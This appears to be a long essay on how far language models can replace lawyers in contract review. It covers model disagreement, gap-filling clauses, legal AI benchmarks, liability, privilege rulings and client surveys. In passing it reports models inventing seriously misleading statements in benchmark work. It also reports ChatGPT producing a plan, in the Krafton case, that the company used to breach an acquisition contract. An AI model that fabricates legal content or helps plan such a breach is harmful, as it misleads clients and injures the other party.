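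Asking one model from both sides takes less effort than asking six models. The customer can tell the model that it represents the supplier, ask which clause prevails, and then ask again in a new conversation, this time saying that it represents the customer. If the answer changes with the side the model represents, the question needs more attention. If the answer stays the same, the customer learns less, as with any repeated question.

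A lawyer would not necessarily do better on the 30 contracts that divided the models. No lawyers read them, but lawyers scored 59% on the original three, close to the models' 57% here. A lawyer can add information that isn't in the contract, such as an earlier draft or an email in which the supplier explained the cap, and can also get the wording changed before the client signs. On this evidence, paying a lawyer only for a second reading of a close call may gain the client very little.

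### Contracts that name a model

Models may also start to influence judges' decisions. *Generative Gap Filling* cites a December 2025 survey of US federal judges in which 62% of respondents had used an AI tool in their judicial work. Arbel and Hoffman would treat a model's prediction as evidence for the judge to weigh, provided the side that submitted it disclosed the model, version, exact prompt and settings. The other side could then run its own query. They acknowledge the worry that this could become as expensive as a contest between expert witnesses, but expect models to agree often enough in ordinary cases to prevent that.

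They also propose that companies choose the model in advance, in what they call a "choice of model" clause. In the software contract it might read:

> **Clause 20.** If this agreement leaves a question open, the parties will first put it to [named model and version], using the instructions in Schedule 3.

Contracts already rely on outside sources to define their words. Derivatives contracts adopt an industry body's definitions, and a 2021 agreement used Merriam-Webster's dictionary for any word it didn't define. A clause that names a language model to interpret the contract would go further, because it selects a method of interpretation, and Arbel and Hoffman concede that some courts might not enforce it.

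Using a language model to fill gaps in a contract could have its main effect before anybody signs. Once both companies know which model will be used, each has a reason to run the draft through it and see what it predicts. They would then leave fewer gaps by accident. The remaining gaps would be harder to interpret, because both companies might have seen the prediction and been content with it, or one might have disliked it and said nothing to avoid endangering the deal. A court would have to find out which, perhaps by examining how each side had used the model while negotiating.

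The clause also has practical problems. Developers withdraw old models, as Grimmelmann and colleagues discovered when they tried to repeat the Famiglio test. Arbel and Hoffman suggest that if a contract names a model without a version, it should cover the model's successors, but then neither company knows at signing what answers the successor will produce. A contract that named several models would still need a fallback, since the six models produced no majority answer on eight of the 119 contracts.

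Naming the model in the contract stops either side from choosing a favourable one after a dispute begins, but a supplier that writes the standard form could still do so beforehand. It could test its most likely disputes on several models and name the one that most often gives answers in its favour. A small customer that signs the form as presented would be bound by that choice if courts enforced it.

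Grimmelmann and colleagues have a more basic objection. If small details of the prompt can change the result, the companies would have to agree on those details for each likely dispute. "Why not negotiate the anticipated disputes directly?" they ask. In the software contract, the companies could add "except for losses under clause 14" to clause 9. This wording is shorter than clause 20 and doesn't depend on any model. The customer can still run the draft through several models before signing, without naming any of them in the contract, and use differences in their answers to find the sentences worth adding.

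## Can language models assess risk and apply a contract to a real situation?

A client who finds a sentence worth adding to a contract still has to decide whether to ask for it. That decision depends on how likely a loss is, how large it would be and how the other side will respond, and the contract contains very little of this information.

### What the conflict between the clauses costs

Suppose the software customer stores medical records with the supplier, so a breach would cost it $3 million instead of the $1 million assumed so far. Suppose also that the chance of a breach is 2% a year.

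1. The chance of three years without a breach is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or 94.12%, which leaves a 5.88% chance of a breach.
2. If the cap in clause 9 prevails, the supplier pays $200,000 and the customer bears the other $2.8 million.
3. If each clause is equally likely to prevail, the customer's expected loss from the conflict is 5.88% × 50% × $2.8 million, or about $82,000. This is an average over many customers in the same position, most of whom would lose nothing.
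4. A lawyer who asks the supplier to exempt clause 14 from the cap has a 60% chance of success, so the request is worth about $49,000.
5. If the customer sends a redraft written by a model, without a lawyer, the chance is 50% and the request is worth about $41,000. The lawyer therefore adds about $8,200.

The customer should compare the lawyer's fee with the $8,200. The lawyer would have added the full $49,000 if the customer would otherwise have signed the contract as presented, but a model now supplies most of that value. Hiring a lawyer for this change is still worthwhile at $3,000 but not at $10,000, unless the higher fee also buys improvements elsewhere in the contract.

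The result depends heavily on how much a breach would cost.

| Cost of a breach | Expected loss from the conflict | Value of a lawyer's request | Value of a request with a model alone | Lawyer adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $1 million | $24,000 | $14,000 | $12,000 | $2,400 |
| $3 million | $82,000 | $49,000 | $41,000 | $8,200 |
| $10 million | $288,000 | $173,000 | $144,000 | $29,000 |

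A $150,000 loss is below the cap, so the supplier owes all of it whichever clause prevails. If that is the largest plausible loss, the customer does not need to resolve the conflict, unless other claims might use up part of the cap. A model that flags the conflict has read the contract correctly whatever the size of the loss, but the warning does not help this customer.

Averages can mislead a small company. A customer with $2 million in the bank would not survive a $2.8 million loss, so it might sensibly pay more than $82,000 to remove the risk. A large company could absorb the loss and rely on the average.

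The cost of a breach also determines which compromise to accept. Suppose the supplier offers a separate $600,000 cap for data breaches. If a breach would cost $1 million, the existing wording gives the customer an even chance of recovering $1 million or $200,000, which averages $600,000. The offer is worth the same and removes the uncertainty. If a breach would cost $3 million, the existing wording is worth $1.6 million on average, before legal costs, so the offer is a bad one. An adviser who doesn't know what a breach would cost can't tell whether the customer should accept.

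### Facts the contract doesn't contain

The client's other contracts can change the calculation as much as this one. If the customer has an insurance policy that pays $2 million after a breach, the conflict costs it about $24,000 instead of $82,000. If the customer has promised a hospital full compensation for lost records, a breach may cost far more than $3 million. The supplier's finances matter too, because its promise to pay in full is worth little if a breach would bankrupt it.

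Bargaining power affects the chance of success. A customer that provides a tenth of the supplier's revenue might have a 90% chance of getting the exception, which makes the request worth $74,000. One of ten thousand small customers might have a 5% chance, which makes it worth about $4,000. The supplier's habits also matter, because a lawyer will do no better than a model if the supplier grants the exception to anyone who asks.

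Delay also costs money. If the new software will save the customer $10,000 a week, five weeks of negotiation would cost $50,000, slightly more than the lawyer's request is worth.

A lawyer who has never worked for the customer doesn't know these facts either. But a lawyer who negotiated with the same supplier last month may know what terms the supplier usually accepts. The customer doesn't know this, so it can't tell a model.

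Large companies have much of the other information in writing. *Extending Harvey's Legal Agent Bench to In-House Contracting* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 500 test tasks that give the model this information along with the contract, in the form of a playbook, emails, internal memos and earlier drafts. In one example, the other side has made several changes, including raising the data-breach indemnity above the general cap. The model has to accept what the parties have already settled, negotiate within its authority, reject unacceptable terms and refer the rest to a person.

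The information may still be hard to find. *Recursa* (2026) uses another Harvey test, set in an invented law firm with 46 clients and 9,288 files. To do the test's 250 tasks, a model must search the files and judge whether what it finds is complete and current. Like a new employee, it starts without much of the firm's knowledge and practice.

In a small company, the owner may be the only person who knows the facts. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* argues that most legal tests of models overstate how useful the models are to people without a lawyer, because experts have already sorted the facts in the questions. People who represent themselves in court may leave out important facts or bury them in a long story. Business owners probably do the same. An owner might ask whether clause 14 covers "a hack" without mentioning that the hackers used an employee's password. If the clause excludes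 breaches caused by the customer's own staff, the model could give a confident answer that doesn't apply to this hack.

A good lawyer would ask how the hackers got in. A model can also produce this question, and an owner can prompt it to by asking for a list of questions before any advice.

### When the model has the facts

Models still fail in some ways even when they have everything they need. The most detailed evidence comes from micro1's *LegalReasonBench*, though little of the benchmark is contract work. Practising lawyers built 50 legal matters with realistic case files and divided them into 122 assignments. A model completes two to five assignments per matter, and in most matters it receives new facts, documents or law after the first assignment. Three AI judges mark the work against the lawyers' weighted criteria.

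In the October 2026 results, Gemini 4 Argon scored 50.8% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 50.6%. Eight models attempted each matter three times, and none completed a matter in full. They completed 9% of the individual assignments without a miss.

micro1 examined samples of the failures to find their causes. In 60 failures that involved a scanned document or an image, the necessary content had reached the model in 48. Usually the model then failed to draw the right legal conclusion from it. In another sample of 48 failures on later assignments, only one came from losing track of earlier work. Most came from the new analysis that the later assignment required.

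Every model was better at spotting an issue than at applying the law to it. Gemini 4 Argon scored 74% for identifying issues and 58% for applying the law. The strongest models also made more wrong statements than some weaker ones. They triggered about a quarter of the penalties that lawyers had set for errors such as misstating a rule. A client could get a long answer that covers the right points but also includes a rule that doesn't apply.

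Missing law was a bigger problem than missing facts. Claude Fable 5.1 stated the governing rule correctly about four times in five when the case file contained the law, but only about two times in five when it had to find the law online. The two groups contained different matters, so the second may also have been harder in other ways. Still, the gap is a problem for a small company, whose owner can tell a model about the medical records but probably can't supply the court decisions on how caps and indemnities interact.

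### Negotiating over several rounds

In a negotiation, an adviser has to combine the client's priorities with a guess about what the other side will accept. RedlineBench, which micro1 published with the legal company Crosby in June 2026, tests whether models can do this. In its three scenarios, an invented start-up called AgentCo negotiates a software contract with a much larger company over four rounds, and models represent both sides. Each model receives the current draft, a description of the deal and its own side's playbook, but not its opponent's.

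Lawyers redlined the same drafts and wrote criteria based on the changes they considered most important. Three AI judges decided by majority vote whether the model had met each criterion.

| Model | Overall score | Opening round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.5% | 30.3% | 55–59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.3% | 22.6% | 54–59% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 45.1% | 21.9% | 51–56% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.4% | 17.9% | 50–59% |

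The opening round is the closest to ordinary contract review, because the model starts with a clean draft and has to decide what to change. It was also the round where the lawyers agreed most about what mattered, so differences in taste are unlikely to explain the low scores. The models did better once the other side's redlines showed what was in dispute. All four models have successors, which may do better.

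The models also pushed back less often than the lawyers thought they should. When the lawyers thought a model should accept the other side's change, it did so 80% to 99% of the time, depending on the model and the round, but when they thought it should push back, it did so only 6% to 50% of the time. micro1 suspects that training has made the models too agreeable.

A simpler explanation may be that a model accepts by default any change it leaves alone. Claude Opus 4.8, which had the largest gap, made about 11 changes per draft, while the lawyers made about 30. Whatever the cause, if the supplier returned a draft that placed clause 14 under the cap, a model with this habit might let the change through. The customer could guard against this by asking for the best argument against each change before deciding whether to accept it.

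The models' edits were also much longer, averaging 318 to 518 characters compared with 101 for the lawyers'. Long edits probably give the other side more to object to. An exception for clause 14 needs only a few words, but a model that rewrites all of clause 9 to add it could reopen points the supplier had already accepted.

### How a model can meet 96% of the criteria and fail most tasks

Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark uses a stricter standard, the all-pass score. It covers 24 areas of law, and each task requires a finished piece of legal work based on a file of documents. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, May 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 led with 7.1%, and that each task took it about 22 minutes and cost about $51. Zhang and colleagues report that the best score had reached 25% by October.

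The 83% figure for individual criteria that often appears beside that 25% comes from an earlier test of a different model. In *Parthenon Law*, Geng and Liu (2026) report running several models on the benchmark's 1,251 public tasks in June. Claude Sonnet 4.6 met 82.8% of the criteria but passed 11.8% of the tasks in full.

Newer results give both scores for the same system. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) reports a November test on 120 private tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* reports a separate run, also on 120 private tasks, that gives no credit for work containing a seriously misleading invented statement.

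| Test | Leading system | Criteria met | Tasks passed in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and Liu, June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83% | 12% |
| Vals AI, November 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 96% | 27% |
| Artificial Analysis | Astra for Law 6.2 | 94% | 21% |

The median public task has 57 criteria, so a model that meets 83% of them misses about ten and one that meets 96% misses about two, and either is enough to fail the task. If misses were spread at random, a model that met 96.3% of criteria, as Gemini 4 Argon did, would meet all 57 only about 12% of the time. Gemini 4 Argon did better than that, which suggests that its misses were concentrated in some tasks.

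How useful these scores are to a client depends on who will check the work. An in-house lawyer who reviews a model's draft benefits a great deal if the number of misses falls from ten to two. An owner who can't spot the remaining two has to rely on the all-pass score, which is still low. The all-pass score also treats all misses alike. Geng and Liu found that missing facts and wrong numbers or dates were the most common identifiable errors, and a wrong date could be harmless or could make a client miss a deadline to cancel.

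Models have clearly improved since May, but the rise from 7% to 27% may overstate the gain. Different organisations ran the tests, and Harvey has since removed 17 criteria that no model could have met. A model must meet every criterion to pass a task, so up to 17 of the 120 private tasks may have been impossible to pass in the earlier runs. Vals AI warns against comparing its November scores with its earlier ones.

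Work that meets nearly all the criteria can still mislead. In the Artificial Analysis run, Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the criteria, more than the leader, but it averaged 1.68 seriously misleading fabrications per task and passed only 8.9% of the tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra met slightly fewer criteria but made such errors in only a few percent of tasks.

Giving a model legal tools and guidance seems to help. OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) describes the product as GPT-6 Astra with settings, tools and context for legal work. In the Artificial Analysis results, version 6.2 of Astra for Law passed 20.8% of tasks, compared with 15.0% for the general GPT-6.2 Astra, a difference of about seven tasks.

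Geng and Liu got a similar result by giving models checklists, legal reference material and programs that check dates and figures. GPT-5.5's pass rate rose from 3.8% of tasks to 11.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from meeting 83% of the individual criteria to 90%, but still passed only 12% of tasks. Geng and Liu took steps to keep answers out of the checklists, but they wrote 1,251 checklists, as many as there were tasks, so some of the gain may not carry over to new work.

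Price is a poor guide to quality on the Vals AI test. Gemini 4 Argon cost $10.55 per task, while Muse Ember passed 25% of tasks for 12 cents each. A good result on one test also doesn't predict a good result on another. Claude Opus 5.5 came third of eight on LegalReasonBench and 29th of 44 on the Vals AI test.

### How well would a lawyer do?

Lawyers wrote the criteria for RedlineBench, LegalReasonBench and the Legal Agent Benchmark, but nobody has published scores for other lawyers on these benchmarks. Several lawyers independently redlined the same RedlineBench drafts, so micro1 could score each lawyer's redlines against the others' criteria. The lawyers would probably score well below 100%, especially in the later rounds, where they agreed less about what mattered. A lawyer given one of Harvey's tasks might also miss two criteria out of 57.

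The available comparisons come from companies that sell legal software. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes a Thomson Reuters test on 50 tasks that would take a lawyer about six hours each. The company's CoCounsel product finished each one in under eight minutes. Experienced lawyers judged its answer stronger than the expert's reference answer on nearly 40% of the tasks, and no better on the rest. Alexander describes only one task in detail, a memo about a competition lawsuit, so the result may not apply to contracts.

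Ivo's April 2026 test did use contracts. According to Leong's *Independent benchmark study*, Ivo's product scored higher than the senior lawyer on judgement, which the test defined as choosing the right outcome for the client. But the test included only one lawyer, and the people who scored the redlines weren't clients affected by the outcome.

None of these tests measured whether a real supplier would agree to a change, so there is no evidence for or against the ten-point advantage that the invented calculation gave the lawyer. A company that negotiates often can estimate this advantage from its own records by comparing how often suppliers accept a lawyer's redlines with how often they accept a model's. The requests need to be similar for the comparison to be fair, because lawyers tend to get the harder ones.

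A company that signs three contracts a year can use a lawyer's fee to calculate how much the lawyer must improve its chance of getting the exception. With $82,000 at stake, a lawyer who charges $4,000 is worth hiring for that clause alone if they raise the chance by at least about five percentage points. With $24,000 at stake, they would have to raise it by about 17 points.

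## What legal protection does a lawyer's advice carry that a model's summary lacks?

Whether a lawyer is worth the fee depends on the chance of a better clause and also on what happens if the advice is wrong. Suppose the software customer signs after reading in a summary that "the Supplier covers data-breach losses in full". Hackers then cause a $1 million loss, and a court decides that clause 9 limits the claim to $200,000. Whether the customer can recover the other $800,000 depends largely on whether a lawyer or a model wrote the summary.

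### A signature binds, read or unread

The contract itself will almost certainly bind the customer. In both the United States and England, a business that signs a contract generally accepts its terms, even if nobody there has read them. The rule is harsh, but it lets each party rely on the other's signature. The English High Court applied it in *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934). Harriet L'Estrange, who ran a café, had signed an order form for a cigarette machine without reading the small print, which excluded the seller's responsibility for faults. The machine soon jammed, and she sued and lost. One of the judges called it "wholly immaterial" whether she had read the form.

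The exceptions are narrow. A court may release a party that the other side deceived, and sometimes one whose mistake the other side knew about. It may also refuse to enforce a grossly unfair term, though much more readily for consumers than for businesses. English law requires some of the liability limits in a company's standard terms to be reasonable.

An English court has refused to let a company rely on a contract term that its employee had summarised wrongly to a customer. In *Curtis v Chemical Cleaning and Dyeing* (1951), a woman took a wedding dress to a cleaner's, where an assistant asked her to sign a receipt. The assistant said it excluded liability for damage to beads and sequins, when in fact it excluded liability for all damage. The dress came back stained, and the Court of Appeal did not let the company rely on the exclusion.

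In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on the airline's website misdescribed its refund rules. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A software customer could make a similar argument if the other party to the contract, the supplier, had a chatbot that wrongly told the customer breach cover was unlimited.

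If the customer chose the model, however, a court has little reason to make the supplier pay for the mistake, because the supplier didn't write the summary and probably never saw it. The same is true if the customer's own lawyer wrote the summary. In both cases the contract binds the customer, who has to seek the $800,000 from whoever advised it.

### Suing the adviser

A lawyer owes the client a duty of reasonable care. Failing to notice clause 9 would be hard to defend, but the customer must also prove that careful advice would have left it better off. That depends on whether the supplier would have agreed to an exception.

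Courts treat this uncertainty in different ways. In *Viner v. Sweet* (2003), the California Supreme Court required clients in this position to prove that they would probably have obtained a better result. English courts can award damages for a lost chance. In *Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons* (1995), solicitors had failed to warn a buyer about liabilities it was taking on, and the buyer had to show only a real chance that the seller would have agreed to better terms. The table applies the two approaches to the software contract, assuming the customer proves everything else.

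| Chance that the supplier would have agreed | Damages in California | Damages in England |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | $800,000 | $480,000 |
| 40% | $0 | $320,000 |

The claim is much harder to win if the lawyer noticed both clauses and advised that clause 14 would probably prevail. A court asks whether a reasonably careful lawyer could have given that advice. If the contract could reasonably be read either way, the answer is usually yes, even if the advice turned out to be wrong.

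A lawyer can still be negligent for hiding doubt about their own reading. In *Barker v Baxendale Walker* (2017), the English Court of Appeal found against a law firm that had not warned its client of a significant risk that its reading of a tax statute was wrong, even though the reading was arguable. By the same reasoning, a lawyer who writes "clause 14 prevails" is more exposed to a negligence claim than one who writes "the chance is perhaps 50% to 70%". The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives lawyers a reason to be candid about close calls, but the client rarely recovers any money. It may also encourage lawyers to send pages of warnings to protect themselves.

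A client who wins a claim against a lawyer can recover only what the lawyer or their insurer can pay. Solicitors' firms in England must carry insurance of at least £2 million or £3 million per claim, depending on how the firm is set up. Most US states don't require lawyers to have insurance, though Oregon and Idaho do, so an American client has reason to ask whether a lawyer is insured. Regulators can also suspend or strike off a lawyer, which may deter carelessness but doesn't repay the client.

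AI companies accept much less responsibility. In the terms of use for individuals that took effect in December 2024, OpenAI warned users not to rely on the output "as a substitute for professional advice" and limited its liability to the greater of $100 or the amount the user had paid in the previous twelve months. An owner who paid $20 a month could recover at most $240 of the $800,000. By contrast, the American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to limit their malpractice liability in advance unless another lawyer represents the client on that point.

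Companies revise their terms often, and a large business may negotiate better terms with a legal software vendor, but the vendor's contract will probably contain a clause similar to clause 9.

### Can the other side read the chat?

Attorney-client privilege keeps confidential communications about legal advice out of court, so a client can usually speak frankly to a lawyer. The privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts. The customer can refuse to reveal what it asked its lawyer about clause 14, but it can't conceal an email in which the supplier explained the cap. Privilege is also weaker for business advice, even from a lawyer. A related protection in US law, the work-product doctrine, covers material prepared because someone expects a lawsuit.

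In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff decided *United States v. Heppner* (2026), apparently the first US case on whether either protection covers a client's own conversations with a chatbot. Prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, an executive, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning that he was a target, he used Anthropic's Claude to write reports on his possible defences. His lawyers had not asked him to do this. The FBI seized about 31 of the documents when it arrested him.

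Rakoff ruled that the prosecutors could read Heppner's conversations with Claude. Claude is not a lawyer, which was enough to defeat the claim of privilege. The conversations were also not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy at the time allowed the company to train Claude on what users typed and to disclose their data to third parties, including regulators. Heppner was also not seeking legal advice from a lawyer. When prosecutors asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, it replied, "I'm not a lawyer and can't provide formal legal advice".

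Heppner later sent the documents to his lawyers, but Rakoff held that this could not make them privileged. Some of the information had come from the lawyers, but Heppner gave up any privilege in it by typing it into Claude. The clients Kyle Mitchell complained about, who paste his advice into chatbots, may run the same risk.

The work-product claim failed because Heppner had acted on his own and the documents did not reveal his lawyers' strategy. Four rulings in civil cases, made at almost the same time or later, went the other way and protected a litigant's preparation with an AI tool. *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes these rulings, which came from federal courts in Michigan and Colorado and state courts in Texas and New York. A litigant generally loses work-product protection by letting an opponent see the material or making it much more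 likely that an opponent will see it, and the courts did not think that typing into a chatbot does either.

The New York case *Assini v Hayward* grew out of a dispute between investors in a lending company. One defendant, John Recchio, had no lawyer and used ChatGPT to prepare his filings. The plaintiffs subpoenaed OpenAI for his prompts, uploads and the resulting text. Justice Rhonda Fischer (2026) cancelled the subpoena but warned Recchio that he could face sanctions if he broke the court's new rules on using AI.

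The Texas case is closer to ordinary business life because the company had lawyers. According to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026), the judge read the withheld ChatGPT conversations privately before ruling that a non-lawyer's conversations can qualify as work product. Lee and colleagues report that he still ordered the company to hand over some pages that were not work product and to identify every document from the other side that it had shared with ChatGPT.

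These rulings probably won't help a customer that asks a model about a contract before signing it, because at that stage nobody expects a lawsuit. New York's rule, as Fischer states it, covers only material prepared "solely in anticipation of litigation". The customer would therefore need attorney-client privilege, and none of the four rulings extended that to a client who consults a model alone.

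This could matter to the dispute over clauses 9 and 14. Suppose the customer asks a chatbot, "The supplier thinks the cap covers data breaches. Should we sign anyway and argue about it later?" If a breach follows, the supplier could use the question as evidence that the customer knew how the supplier read the contract. If the customer had asked its lawyer instead, the question could have stayed private.

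Such evidence proved damaging for Changhan Kim, chief executive of the games company Krafton. Krafton had bought the studio Unknown Worlds for $500 million, plus up to $250 million if the studio's revenue was high enough. The contract left the studio's leaders in control and allowed Krafton to dismiss them only for cause. A colleague warned Kim that dismissing them would probably not cancel the extra payment and might lead to a lawsuit. Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) recounts what happened next in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*.

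Kim asked ChatGPT, which also told him the payment would be difficult to cancel. It then produced a plan that included locking the studio out of its publishing platform, and Krafton followed most of the plan. Kim admitted deleting some relevant conversations, but his messages to colleagues about those conversations survived. Will found that Krafton had broken the contract and that its stated reasons for the dismissals were pretexts. She reinstated the studio's chief executive and extended the period for earning the payment. The law firm Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* concludes from the case that an executive's own chats may not be privileged if a lawyer isn't involved.

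### Using a model at a lawyer's direction

Rakoff left open the possibility of a different result if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, because the model might then "arguably" have acted like a skilled professional working for the lawyer. US courts already extend privilege to some professionals in that role, such as an accountant who helps the lawyer understand a client's finances. But Rakoff did not have to decide the point, so a company that relies on it is taking a risk.

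Paying for a business version of a chatbot solves only part of the problem. *Federal Court Rejects Privilege Assertion for AI-Generated Research* (Del Pizzo and Singh, 2026) suggests that a court might rule differently on a tool that doesn't train on what users enter. That would answer Rakoff's concern about confidentiality, but the tool still wouldn't be a lawyer. *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) argues that Rakoff's reasoning applies to some business products that let non-lawyers ask legal questions, and advises companies to have lawyers oversee the use of those products.

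| Who uses the model, and why | Likely protection in the United States |
|---|---|
| An owner alone, to review a contract before signing | Little or none |
| An owner alone, to prepare for a civil lawsuit over the contract | Work-product protection in the four civil rulings |
| An employee, because the company's lawyer asked for help with legal advice | Perhaps privilege, especially if the tool is confidential |
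| The company's lawyer, to prepare advice | Probably the same as the lawyer's other work, if the tool is confidential |

The law may yet change. *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor* (Langan, Herrera and Nugent, 2026) discusses a criticism of *Heppner* by Bridget Mary McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, and Shlomo Klapper, who runs an AI company that serves courts. McCormack and Klapper think Rakoff wrongly treated Claude as a person who had heard a secret. They would treat it like an online word processor, and ask first whether the information was privileged and then whether using the tool gave up that privilege.

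Langan and colleagues reply that a word processor isn't known to repeat one user's text to another, whereas researchers have extracted training data from language models. They accept that the risk for any one prompt may be tiny. The critics seem more persuasive on this point, since people also trust email providers that could in theory leak their messages. But the critics' test would mainly help clients who paste a lawyer's advice into a model, because an owner who has never spoken to a lawyer would fail its first step.

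English courts are unlikely to be more generous without new legislation. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court refused to extend legal advice privilege to accountants for their tax advice, even though accountants often give the same advice as lawyers.

### Who may sell legal advice

US states generally forbid people without a law licence from advising others on their particular legal problems. The rules restrict sellers of advice, so an owner who asks a model about the company's own contract doesn't break them. They normally permit general information, such as an explanation of what an indemnity does. Telling a paying customer whether clause 14 covers last week's hack looks much more like legal advice, and a chatbot can do both in one conversation.

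In 1999, long before language models, a federal court banned the sale in Texas of Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that helped people fill in legal forms. The state legislature quickly changed the law to allow such software if it clearly stated that it was no substitute for a lawyer's advice. A seller can therefore use a disclaimer to keep a product lawful and limit its own liability, but in doing so it tells customers not to rely on the product for the purpose they probably bought it for.

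Regulators can act against exaggerated claims too. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission finalised an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". The company had to pay $193,000 and stop claiming without evidence that its service performed like a human lawyer.

England restricts legal work much less. Only certain activities, such as conducting a court case or preparing some property documents, require authorisation. Advice on a software contract isn't one of them, so an AI company can sell it without employing a solicitor. Its customers then have no legal regulator to complain to and no guarantee that the company is insured.

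Garfield.Law needed authorisation because it helps businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, approved it in 2025 as the first law firm to provide its services through AI. The system needs the client's approval before each step, and it isn't allowed to propose case law, because the regulator saw a high risk that it would invent material. Named solicitors remain responsible for the work, and the firm must carry the usual insurance. Garfield.Law doesn't review contracts, but these safeguards aren't specific to debt collection.

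Most US states bar non-lawyers from owning law firms, but Arizona has licensed firms with outside owners since 2021. The accounting group KPMG got a licence in 2025, and the AI company Eudia opened a law firm there the same year. These firms still need lawyers, who owe clients the usual duties. The reform lets a software company own the law firm that is responsible for its software's work.

### Buying the protection separately

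If models come to read contracts as well as lawyers do, the protection that comes with a lawyer's advice may be the most lasting reason to pay for it. But a software company could offer some of that protection by promising to pay when its product misses a serious conflict. Suppose one contract in twenty contains a conflict like the one between clauses 9 and 14, the product misses one in ten of these conflicts, and each miss costs the client $24,000 on average. The expected cost is then $120 per contract. Even with a generous margin for the seller, many clients would pay less for this guarantee than for an hour of a lawyer's time.

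Insurers have reason to be careful, though, because a fault in a popular model could affect thousands of contracts at once, while one lawyer's bad habit affects only that lawyer's clients. In Arbel and Hoffman's experiments, all six models got the same five contracts wrong, so running a second model would not always remove the risk. A seller would probably also cap its payouts and exclude questions on which competent lawyers disagree. The customer would then be covered for a missed clause but not for a wrong answer about which clause prevails. A lawyer's insurance usually won't pay for that either, unless the lawyer failed to mention the doubt, so the lawyer's advantage is smaller than it seems.

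Privilege is harder to replace because companies can't sell it, and only a court or legislature can extend it. In 1998, Congress gave clients of accountants and other authorised tax advisers a limited privilege that doesn't apply in criminal cases. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) argue in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner* that Rakoff's ruling threatens the access to legal services that AI tools can provide. The burden does fall most heavily on people who can't afford a lawyer, since they have nobody else to ask in confidence. But a broad privilege for chatbot conversations would also hide useful evidence, and might have kept the court from seeing Kim's plan to take over the studio.

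Under current rules, a law firm can let a model do the first reading and still owe its client a duty of care, so the client gets both the model's speed and a lawyer's protection. The client should check that a law firm is giving the advice, because a company founded by lawyers may sell only software, on terms that make the customer responsible for checking every answer.

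## Which parts of contract advice do clients value and pay for?

Law firms that use a model to read contracts quickly and a lawyer to approve the result now publish their prices, mostly between $100 and $600 per contract. What clients pay is good evidence of what they value, but few of these prices show how much is for the reading and how much is for the lawyer's judgement. Surveys and experiments help to show how much clients value each, though people don't always buy what they say they prefer.

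### What legal departments say

Companies with their own lawyers say they want to buy less from law firms. The legal software company Everlaw and Wakefield Research surveyed 300 US in-house professionals for Everlaw's *In-House Innovation Report* (2026). Among teams that use law firms, 54% had already sent out less work because of AI, and another 44% expected to within a year. Most also thought their law firms' use of AI had saved them money: 13% called the savings significant, 56% moderate and 23% slight, while 8% had seen none (Pasternak, *New Research*, 2026).

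A year earlier, Everlaw and the Association of Corporate Counsel, a professional body for in-house lawyers, ran a similar survey of 657 people. In that survey, 59% said they had seen no savings from law firms' use of AI (Everlaw, 2025). A drop from 59% to 8% in one year is surprisingly large. Some of it may come from differences in who answered, because Everlaw worked with a different partner each time. Many of the 2025 respondents also didn't know whether their law firms used AI, so they were unlikely to credit it with savings.

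In the 2025 survey, 78% of respondents saw an opportunity to bring more drafting in-house and 71% more contract management, but only 29% said the same of parts of mergers or litigation. Everlaw's chief legal officer, Gloria Lee, likewise expects law firms to lose mainly tasks where clients need their labour more than their expertise.

Harbor's 2025 survey of law departments also supports this. *The scrambled competitive map* (Roberts and Wilkins, 2026) reports that 65% of departments had deliberately kept work in-house over the previous two years, and that the share expecting to spend more on outside counsel fell from 58% to 37%.

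These figures count departments rather than dollars, so a company that sent out one fewer contract counts as much as one that halved its legal bill. Juro's *Law firms face cliff edge as clients prepare to insource with AI* (2026) is one of the few surveys with data on amounts. Of the more than 130 senior lawyers surveyed, 68% thought AI could bring over 10% of their outside work in-house, but only 20% thought it could bring in over 25%. The Professions Cloud's *Clients Are Doing the AI Math* (2026) presents Everlaw's results alongside a report from Clio, another legal software company, that AI is raising billable hours.

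Clients may also keep paying for work they don't particularly value. In Axiom's *80% of In-House Teams Plan to Bring Law Firm Work Back In-House* (2026), 61% of legal departments said they sent work to law firms simply because they always had.

Everlaw, Juro and Axiom all sell alternatives to the traditional law firm, so they benefit if companies believe everyone else is leaving. They also surveyed mostly lawyers and did not ask the sales managers who need the contracts. A legal department may care about its budget and tedious work, while a sales manager with a customer ready to sign probably cares more about the delay.

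### Does it matter who gives the advice?

Experiments can test whether people value a lawyer's involvement or only the text of the advice. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) showed 100 people in the UK answers to 18 short legal problems about traffic, planning and property. A lawyer and ChatGPT had each answered every problem, and participants saw nine answers from each. They rated how confident they would feel acting on them, from 1 to 9.

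| | Model's advice | Lawyer's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who didn't know the source | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Participants who knew the source | 7.42 | 7.30 |

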